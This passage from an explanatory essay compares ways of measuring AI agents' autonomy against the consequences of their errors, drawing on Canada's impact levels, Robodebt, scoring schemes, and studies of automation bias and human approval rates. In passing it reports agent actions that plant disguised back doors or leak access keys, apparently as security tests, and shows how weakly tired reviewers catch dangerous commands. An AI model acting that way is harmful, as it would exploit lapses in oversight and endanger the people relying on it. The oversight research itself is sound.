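To estimate what was at stake, Stein matched each tool to a work task and each task to an occupation. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes a survey in which workers rate the impact of their decisions. Stein scaled these ratings from 0 to 100 and called a tool low-stakes if its occupation scored below 50, medium-stakes from 50 to 75 and high-stakes above 75. Most action tools were medium-stakes, in occupations such as computer systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted.

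An occupation's rating is a rough guide to the stakes of a tool. Stein points out that tools in high-stakes occupations usually help with the less important parts of the job, so a medical tool might process images but not authorise prescriptions. The rating can also understate the stakes. A package for grading students in bulk is among the low-stakes examples, although one mistake with it could give a whole class the wrong marks. A browser has no fixed stakes, because an agent can use it to read the news or to empty a bank account. General tools of this kind made up half of downloads by the end of the period.

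As part of work with the Bank of England, Stein also counted servers with tools that can execute payments. The number grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so this doesn't show that developers were favouring payments. But it does mean many more agents could be given the power to spend money.

### How O\*NET asks about decisions

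O\*NET is also useful here because its surveys separate several things that people often combine when they talk about AI autonomy. They include one question about how often a worker must make decisions that affect other people or the employer's money and reputation, another about what results those decisions usually have, and a third about how much freedom the job gives the worker to decide without supervision. Singulariki, a website that republishes the data, gives the wording in *Frequency of Decision Making*, *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* and *Freedom to Make Decisions*. O\*NET also lists "Consequence of Error" as a separate item.

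Stein used the question about results, which aren't quite the same as the harm from a mistake. A manager who chooses between two good suppliers every week greatly affects the company's finances, but may do little damage by picking the slightly worse one. A pharmacist's decisions usually have an unremarkable result, the patient getting the right pills, but a mistake could kill someone. The item on the consequence of error would probably better match what a regulator wants to know about an AI system.

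The scale also makes Stein's main result less informative than it looks. Across 894 occupations, the average rating for the impact of decisions is 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 70 out of 100 when rescaled proportionally. The average occupation is therefore medium-stakes by Stein's cut-offs, and action tools would mostly fall in the middle band even if developers built them for occupations at random. The ratings also come from workers describing their own jobs, who may be inclined to think their decisions matter.

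### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government uses a score of this general kind to decide how much supervision an automated system needs. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that a department must complete before it uses software to make or support decisions about people's rights or benefits. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the department's precautions. The score as a percentage of the maximum puts the system at one of four levels.

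| Level | Score | Typical impact | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | A person |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That text also requires a department's most senior official to approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a Level IV system. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the boundary between Levels II and III and added that people must review the system's output for accuracy at the higher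 levels. The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Under the current guidance, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

One advantage of this approach over a plain count is that a department can't avoid the rule by pointing out that its system decides few cases alone. The duty depends on what those decisions do to people.

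But the score depends less on consequences than its name suggests. The 20 questions on impact are worth 52 points and the one on the type of decision is worth 8, for a total of 60 out of 169. Questions about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type and nothing elsewhere would get 36% and land at Level II, where it may decide alone. This case is artificial, since a system with such serious effects would almost certainly hold sensitive data too, but it shows that low scores on other questions can offset a severe impact.

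Precautions can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 90 points is at 53%, so a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, and a person no longer has to make that decision. Some precautions, such as a good appeals process, reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Others, such as consulting the right people during the design, may make errors rarer but not less harmful.

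### Expected loss and shared faults

A bank with data on its errors can go further than four levels and estimate its expected unsupervised loss in dollars. If each of $n$ decisions has a chance $p$ of being wrong and each wrong one costs $\ell$, a decision costs $p \times \ell$ on average. Averages add up, so the total is:

$$E[L] = n \times p \times \ell$$

For System B, this gives the $200,000 a month from the earlier example.

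The formula holds whether or not errors are independent, which makes it convenient, but its result can hide a catastrophe. System B's errors could be independent, with each loan having a one-in-200 chance of being bad. Or the system could work perfectly for 199 months out of 200, then make all 2,000 loans bad in the remaining month because of a single fault. That month would cost $40 million, which averages out to $200,000 a month over the 200 months, the same as with independent errors.

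| Monthly loss | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Typical month | About $200,000 | $0 |
| Level that 99% of months don't exceed | $360,000 | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of months | About $390,000 | $20 million |
| Month in which the fault occurs | – | $40 million |

If the errors were independent, the bank would see more than 20 bad loans in a month only about once in 50 years. It could treat the losses as a running cost and cover them by charging slightly more interest. A bank with $30 million of capital could do this indefinitely, but the shared fault would bankrupt it.

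A tail measure describes how bad the bad periods are. The best known is expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst 1% (or some other small share) of periods. With the shared fault, half of the worst 1% of months have a $40 million loss and the other half have none, so the expected shortfall is $20 million, about 50 times the figure for independent errors.

Some firms instead measure tail risk by the level that losses stay within 99% of the time. By this measure, the shared fault looks safer than independent errors, because it occurs in only half a percent of months and the measure excludes losses beyond the 99th percentile.

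Shared faults are a particular worry with AI because one model may make every decision. One faulty update could cause ten thousand copies of a model to start approving bad loans at once, whereas ten loan officers are unlikely to do so even if they learned from the same manual. Stein notes that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a problem in one model can affect every agent built on it. If ten banks used the same model as System B, they could all have their $40 million month at the same time. Stein describes cascades across whole sectors as mostly theoretical so far.

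The numbers for tail measures are hard to get. In the example, the bank has a 74% chance of going five years without seeing the fault, and its records for that time would show no losses, so it can't estimate the tail from experience. It can, however, ask how much damage a single fault could do if it affected every decision, and how long the fault would take to notice. For System A, which sorts messages, such a fault would cause 9,800 errors at $5 each, or $49,000 a month. Even System A's worst month would therefore cost less than System B's average month, as long as each misfiled message still costs $5 when thousands are misfiled at once.

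### Robodebt

Large losses can also come from many small decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, is probably the best-documented case. It was simple rule-based automation rather than AI in the modern sense, but applying one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people has the same effect whatever the technology.

The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered longer periods. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the numbers differed and the person didn't supply enough information to explain why, the government decided that the person owed a debt.

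Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that they had failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the first settlement found that officials should have foreseen this, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

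The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge Beach (2026) repeats these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. On average, about A$4,070 was claimed and A$1,970 recovered per person. Both averages are far smaller than one of System B's bad loans. But even ignoring the exchange rate, System B would need more than 300 years of average losses to match the total the Commonwealth recovered.

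The amounts claimed aren't an exact measure of the harm. When officials recalculated the debts properly, some people turned out to owe as much as the government had taken, or more. For many others, the money was the smaller part of the harm. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. A$2,000 may also matter far more to someone living on benefits than to a bank, so a measure that counts only dollars will understate harm to poor people.

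Small decisions can therefore do more harm in total than large ones, and an assessor who rated Robodebt by the stakes of a typical decision would have badly underestimated it. The case for weighing decisions by their consequences still holds, because expected loss includes the number of decisions, but those who prefer to count decisions are right that volume matters. Robodebt also shows why errors that share a cause are so dangerous. If officials had worked case by case and got 1% of the cases wrong, about 4,300 people would have received false demands.

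Robodebt also shows that stopping a faulty system may take much longer than finding the fault. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry published by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for debts. Yet the government kept the scheme going for almost three more years. Estimates of how much harm a fault could do should therefore count the time until someone stops the system.

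The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through this scheme. The inquiry instead put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million, in a passage the responsible minister read out (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). That figure predates a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

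### Judging harm before it happens

People who prefer to count decisions can object that all these weights depend on someone's judgement, made before anyone knows what the harm will be. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a study of how other fields have used impact assessments, similarly argues that somebody has to decide which effects count as impacts, whose interests matter and who does the assessing, and that those choices affect how far anyone can hold the system's owners to account.

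In the guidance for its questionnaire, the Canadian government acknowledges that risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. It also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that has investigated less can get a lower score. Choosing the highest-scoring option would be safer, but it would push many harmless systems up a level. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review systems at Levels II to IV. This review is a check on optimistic answers, but a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids it.

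Forecasts of harm are uncertain, as the objection says, but they often don't need to be precise. System B's expected loss is about 200 times System A's, so an assessor could be wrong by a factor of ten about each and still rank them correctly. Estimating the ceiling on a system's losses takes even less forecasting, because the ceiling follows from the system's permission and its volume of decisions. A department can also correct its estimates later using complaints, appeals and refunds. Canada requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

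The record suggests that the harm Robodebt caused could have been foreseen. Beach quotes the inquiry's finding that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began, and that policy advisers had warned the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

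An impact questionnaire would have been little use if the same officials had filled it in the same way. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that Canada's rules exempt software that only automates calculations or applies criteria set out in law. Robodebt should not have qualified for the exemption, since it matched data to make assessments about people and the law didn't authorise averaging. But someone who claimed that the assessment of income wasn't changing could have argued that it qualified. An assessor from outside the department, with access to the legal advice, would have been much more likely to score it correctly.

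Even an honest assessor will miss some kinds of harm. The 2026 settlement created a new category of claimant for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had contributed to that death. They had no claim under the original lawsuit, and no settlement included them until eleven years after the scheme began.

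## Keeping the two measures apart and reporting both

Suppose a bank has two AI agents. One can send wire transfers of any size, but an employee has to approve each transfer. The other sends meeting reminders without asking anyone. The two could get the same score on a measure that combines supervision with consequence, because close supervision of the payment agent offsets the harm it could do. If someone switches off the approval step to save time, the payment agent could empty an account the same day, while the reminder agent still couldn't do much worse than cause a missed meeting. A manager who had seen only the combined score would have had no particular reason to protect the approval step.

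Cases like this are the main argument for measuring supervision and consequence separately. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use a five-level scale for each. Their autonomy scale follows Feng and colleagues' user roles. Their agency scale covers what a system can perceive and affect. At its lowest level, a model works only on text someone gives it. The middle levels cover internal tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that people can easily undo. The highest level covers payments, final submissions and other changes that are hard to undo. Safin and Balta hold that reversibility depends on the action and not on who approves it, so a payment is just as hard to recall when an employee has signed for it.

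They also raise the best objection to their own scheme, which is that the two dimensions are linked in practice. When people have fewer chances to correct an agent's errors, the organisation has to restrict what the agent can do. An agent that reads new legislation and posts briefings can therefore run alone, while an agent that updates official records should wait for a person to trigger each step. But this is advice for setting up a system. To check whether an organisation has followed it, an auditor needs to know both how closely people supervise the agent and what the agent can do.

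### Scoring an agent's code

Cihon and colleagues rated both dimensions without running the agent. They read its orchestration code, which passes messages between the language model, its tools and its user. They tested the method on applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents, and rated five features as lower, middle or higher in autonomy.

| Dimension | Feature | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
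|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Oversight | Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Interactions with no set end |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

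A rating often depends on a single setting. AutoGen, for example, lets a developer choose whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

Three researchers rated ten applications, five of them among the most popular and five chosen as significant for other reasons. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven never consulted the user, but the two groups only partly overlapped. For example, GPT-Academic could run any code in an open environment but always consulted its user, while AutoTx never consulted its user but had a fixed set of tools in a protected environment.

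Cihon and colleagues don't add up the ratings, and their results show why doing so would be a mistake. If each feature were scored from 1 to 3, four of the ten applications would tie at 11 points out of 15. Two of the four, Composio and h2oGPT, would have the maximum 6 points for impact, while AutoTx would have 4 and reach the same total because it has less oversight.

The raters agreed fairly well overall. Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.64 across all the features, with 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The raters agreed least on what an agent could do, partly because developers add tools of their own or bring in other frameworks. These figures are rough because they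 come from only ten applications.

Inspecting code takes few resources, and an assessor can do it before the agent can cause any damage. Inspection can also reveal a developer's risky choices. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default that keeps an agent's code in a protected environment.

Inspection can't reveal how a system behaves once people use it. An agent may respond to its users in unexpected ways, depend on outside data that changes, or alter its surroundings in ways that affect its later decisions. The code may show that an agent asks for approval, but not whether anyone reads the request. It may show that the agent can send email, but not whether the messages go to a test account or to a bank's customers.

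### Scoring a million tool calls

Anthropic studied agents already in use. In addition to its Claude Code session measures, it examined 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own products on its models. It had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and separately for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant that it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then clustered similar actions and averaged the scores in each cluster.

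| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking system health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised back doors that leak access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

If we combine autonomy and risk into one number, the ranking of the health checks and the patient records depends on the method. The health checks look more worrying if we average the two scores (4.6 against 3.8), but the patient records look more worrying if we multiply them (14.1 against 8.8). Neither calculation has much justification, because Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions and not as precise measurements.

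An agent with access to patient records can also do harm without changing anything. Safin and Balta's agency scale ranks read-only access below even writing a draft that someone can delete, but showing a medical record to the wrong person is very hard to undo.

When Anthropic plotted all the clusters, few combined high autonomy with high risk. The company suspects that many of the riskiest clusters, including attempts to leak data, were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades had gone through.

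Some of the totals are reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 calls, and we can't tell from the totals how many of those had a person involved. If people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in others, about 2,200 irreversible calls had nobody involved. The number could be anything from zero to all 8,000, because about 270,000 calls in the sample had no apparent human involvement. A regulator would probably care more about this number than about either percentage, and finding it requires counting how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved.

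Anthropic judged each call separately because it couldn't link its customers' calls into sessions. An agent might look up a bank customer's details, change the postal address and order a replacement card. Each call looks routine, but together they could let a thief take over the account.

The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

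Averages can hide dangerous actions too. A cluster with 990 calls at a risk of 2 and ten at a risk of 10 has an average risk of about 2.1, so it looks harmless on the chart. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use might not appear at all.

### A profile with four dimensions

Some researchers think two dimensions are too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the agent's ability to affect its environment, which is close to consequence. Goal complexity is how many steps and competing aims the agent can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They rate each dimension from 0 to 5 and illustrate the method with four systems, all fairly old now.

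| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. The other two dimensions, goal complexity and generality, help with different decisions. More complex goals make an agent's work harder to check. A tester can compare a summary with one a person wrote, but it is much harder to tell whether a long plan balanced several aims well. Generality affects who should regulate the agent, because a general system's faults can spread from one industry to another.

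The extra detail is useful for designing tests but less useful for deciding where to put a reviewer, since a bank cannot work out what an error would cost from goal complexity or generality. Lassiter and Bent also class this scheme among those that rely on capability benchmarks, so a profile may reflect what a system could do more than what its owner allows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do recognise that deployment matters, and say that giving the same model new tools can greatly change its profile.

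Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating combines how much control an agent has with whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent can affect the world only through people). A program with complete control of a simulation gets a 3, and so does a robot with limited control over physical objects, although only the robot could injure someone. They present these ratings as rough guides that may need adjusting.

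*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) goes further, with seven dimensions. It scores each one twice, once while the system is working on a user's task and once while it is idle. It reports the two averages side by side without combining them, but treats the full set of separate scores as the meaningful result.

### How weights decide the ranking

Despite these objections, combined scores are popular, and some are carefully designed. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for banks:

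$$R = 0.6 \times (I \times A) + 0.4 \times T$$

Here $I$ is the greatest potential harm from a wrong output, rated from 1 to 10. $A$ is autonomy, rated from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). $T$ is a score for the agent's tools, in which a tool with irreversible effects counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. Agents that score at least 28.5 out of 38 are in Tier 1 and get the toughest tests, including attempts to trick them with malicious instructions. Those that score below 15.2 are in Tier 3 and need only checks on their outputs.

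Capping $T$ at 20 keeps an agent from ranking too high just because it has many tools. One of the 17 agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank searches company documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool points to $I \times A$ would give it a score of 32, near the top tier, but under the capped formula it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

The formula works less well for the payment agent from the start of this section. With the maximum impact of 10 and approval for every action, $I \times A$ is 10, the same as for an agent with an impact of 2 that nobody reviews. Even with the highest tool score, the payment agent gets only 14 and falls in Tier 3. The agent is safer while the approval step works, but the bank would be giving its lightest tests to an agent that could become one of its most dangerous when someone changes a setting.

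The formula may also count human approval twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj's example of an impact of 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation, while an agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker has an impact of 5. Adding an approval step at a bank could lower both $I$ and $A$, and their product would then fall from 50 to 5, instead of to the 10 it would reach if only $A$ fell.

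The two bank systems described earlier show how much a combined score depends on its weights. System A, which sorts messages, makes 98% of its decisions without supervision, while System B, which approves business loans, makes 20% of its decisions that way. Suppose an assessor rates the consequences of errors at 5 out of 100 for System A and 80 for System B, then takes a weighted average of each system's consequence rating and its percentage of unsupervised decisions.

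| Weight on unsupervised share | System A | System B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.1 | 38.0 | System A |
| 50% | 51.5 | 50.0 | System A, barely |
| 30% | 32.9 | 62.0 | System B |

The two systems swap ranks when the weight is about 49%. The assessor cannot determine from the messages or the loans whether the right weight is 45% or 55%, so the ranking depends as much on the assessor's choice as on the systems.

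People who build indices of countries and universities have long known about this problem. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of six such indices, describes how to test a score by recalculating it with different weights and ways of combining the parts. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes such tests of its own country ranking. The choice of method affected the results for a few countries, especially those in the middle of the ranking.

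The choice of weights doesn't always matter much. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compared a simple average with 16 alternatives, using ten fictitious countries, and 13 of the alternatives gave results whose correlation with the average was between 0.88 and 0.99. The choice matters least when the indicators mostly rise and fall together, and more for countries that do well on some indicators and badly on others.

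A sensible organisation supervises its most consequential decisions most closely, so many of its systems will score high on one measure and low on the other, as Systems A and B do. Combined scores are least reliable for such systems. When a ranking is this sensitive to how the measures are combined, the wellbeing review advises asking whether a single score is justified and reporting the separate indicators beside it.

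Expected unsupervised loss is also a single number, but it needs no weights because it is an amount in dollars. A bank with good data should calculate it. But it doesn't show which decisions the loss comes from, which the bank needs to know before it can assign a reviewer.

### A table by consequence band

A table can show this by sorting decisions into bands by how much one wrong decision could cost and giving the unsupervised share in each band. The table below does this for the two bank systems, using the same monthly totals as before. It assumes that the 200 messages a clerk checks are fraud reports, and that officers approve every loan that could lose the bank more than $50,000.

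| System | Possible loss per decision | Decisions | Unsupervised | Unsupervised share | Loss if every unsupervised decision were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under $100 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 100% | $49,000 |
| A | $100–$10,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| B | $100–$10,000 | 600 | 500 | 83% | $2.5 million |
| B | $10,000–$50,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% | $37.5 million |
| B | Over $50,000 | 6,400 | 0 | 0% | $0 |

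System A's 98% now looks harmless, because all of its unsupervised decisions are in the lowest band. System B's 20% looks worse than before. Half of its loans in the $10,000–$50,000 band go out without approval. At an error rate of one in 200, those unapproved loans account for $187,500 of its $200,000 expected loss, so the spare reviewer should be assigned to that band.

The table gives the number of decisions as well as the share because many small losses can add up to a large one, as they did in Robodebt. The last column covers the possibility that one fault affects every decision at once.

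For harms that people can't sensibly price, an organisation could define the bands by how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, as Canada's impact levels partly do. The bands should describe what could happen if the decision were wrong, whether or not anyone checks it. Otherwise approval would count twice, as it may in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula.

### A limit for each band

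Managers and regulators can fairly object that they need one answer, not a table. A committee with forty agents to approve can't debate every row, and a regulator has to be able to tell a bank whether it has complied. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) meets this need by sorting agents that companies build for their own use into risk tiers. The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would similarly give outsiders a short description of how an agent behaves.

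A table can also give a single answer if the organisation sets a limit for each band and passes a system only when it is within all of them, so that a good result in one band cannot make up for a bad one in another. Aviation regulators already use this kind of rule for equipment failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for one category of vertical take-off aircraft allow a probability of one in a billion for catastrophic failures and one in a thousand for minor ones.

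Canada's directive on automated decisions is a simpler version. In effect, the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows all decisions to be made unsupervised at the two lower impact levels and none at the two higher ones. Under the Government of Canada's guidance, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the impact assessment by adding a reviewer.

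Limits between 0% and 100% are harder to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests setting autonomy separately for each class of task, at the level where expected harm and the cost of review balance. Suppose an officer's review of a loan costs the bank $100 and catches every bad loan. If one loan in 200 goes bad, a review pays for itself when a bad loan would lose the bank at least $20,000. Review is then never worthwhile for loans that could lose less than $10,000, and always worthwhile for those that could lose more than $50,000. If a quarter of the loans in the $10,000–$50,000 band would lose less than $20,000, the bank could set its limits for the three bands at 100%, 25% and 0%.

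System A passes because all of its unsupervised decisions are in the lowest band, where a review would cost far more than it saved. System B fails in one band, where 50% of its decisions are unsupervised and the limit is 25%. To comply, the bank would have officers approve another 750 loans a month, or about 25 a day, at a cost of $75,000. If the system then approved alone only loans that would lose less than $20,000 if they went bad, the expected loss in that band would fall from $187,500 to at most $75,000. The loss in a month when one fault made every unsupervised loan bad would fall from $40 million to at most $17.5 million, which a bank with $30 million of capital would survive.

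A single limit on the overall unsupervised share would be much easier to get around. If the regulator set it at 15%, the bank could comply by having officers approve the 500 smallest unsupervised loans, but about 94% of the expected loss would remain.

Limits for each band have loopholes too. A bank could split a $60,000 loan into two $30,000 loans to move it into a lower band, so the rule should apply to the bank's total lending to each borrower. A limit on the share also allows more unsupervised loans as the business grows. If System B handled twice as many loans, 25% would mean 1,500 unsupervised loans in the middle band instead of 750, so the bank should probably limit the number as well.

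Someone still has to choose the bands and the limits, and people will disagree about them. But it is much easier for a board to argue sensibly about how many $30,000 loans the system may make without approval than about whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.6.

Under these limits, every approval counts as real supervision. An officer with 25 more loans to approve each day might start signing them without reading the files, and the bank would then meet its limits but make just as many bad loans.

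## Whether a person's presence makes a decision supervised

People disagree about whether an officer who approves loans without reading the files is supervising those decisions. The answer affects both the unsupervised share and the expected unsupervised loss, because these measures leave out every loan that somebody approved.

On one view, a decision is supervised if a person has the power to refuse it. If a lending system can't make a loan until a loan officer agrees, the officer is responsible for the loan, and a borrower or regulator knows whom to ask about it. An auditor can check the software's settings to confirm that the officer's approval is required.

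The rival view is that supervision exists only where reviewers actually catch errors. On this view, an officer who would sign anything adds a signature and a delay but no supervision. Supervision is then a matter of degree, measured by the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and stops.

Whether a person has the power to refuse is a sensible test of who should answer for a loss, and the test requires no data on errors. But it can't be used to predict the loss, because one loan officer with that power may stop nine bad loans in ten while another stops none.

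### How many errors reviewers catch

Psychologists studied this problem long before people reviewed the work of language models. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), covers two related failings. Complacency is paying too little attention to automation that usually works, and it appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. Automation bias is giving too much weight to the automation's advice, which leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems that the system didn't flag.

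Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem either, because automation bias can also affect teams.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

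An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
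|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also incorrectly rated about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying. The suggestions came from the experimenters, not a working product, so the percentages may not carry over to a real clinic.

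Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test of people supervising Claude Code. In the test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment where the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

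People refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model examines each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Developers working on their own live systems would probably check commands more carefully than paid testers with nothing at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing approvals with the automated check by default. But even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

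The test also suggests that a tired approver adds little to a good automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and software tended to miss the same commands, so a bank shouldn't assume that its staff will catch the errors its software misses.

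Reviewers do better in some settings. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical AI system called AMIE, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements). The trial found that overseeing cardiologists usually identified them, and that doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. But these doctors were specialists assessing complex cases, which is very different from clicking through a hundred requests to run a command. The 6.5% figure also excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, because it is based on their own reports.

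Wrong advice can also make reviewers worse than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A bank that tested its officers on loan files without the system's recommendation would therefore probably overestimate how often they catch errors.

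One way to raise the rate is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, an officer who first assesses every loan from scratch saves little time by having the system. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance. They help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

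### What an approval rate can show

Few organisations know how often their reviewers catch bad decisions, but many can look up how often those reviewers approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and attributed users no longer paying close attention to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

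A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one dangerous request.

The approval rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate if we know from another source how many requests were dangerous. If an audit found 60 dangerous requests among the 1,000, a reviewer who refused 30 requests caught at most half of the dangerous ones. The true figure could be much lower, because some of the 30 may have been harmless.

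Approval rates are more informative when compared across different kinds of request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They evidently read the plans, but some of the rejections must reflect taste, as when a developer prefers another way to build something, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. Still, the difference suggests that people supervise better when they have a few substantial things to judge than when they have hundreds of small ones.

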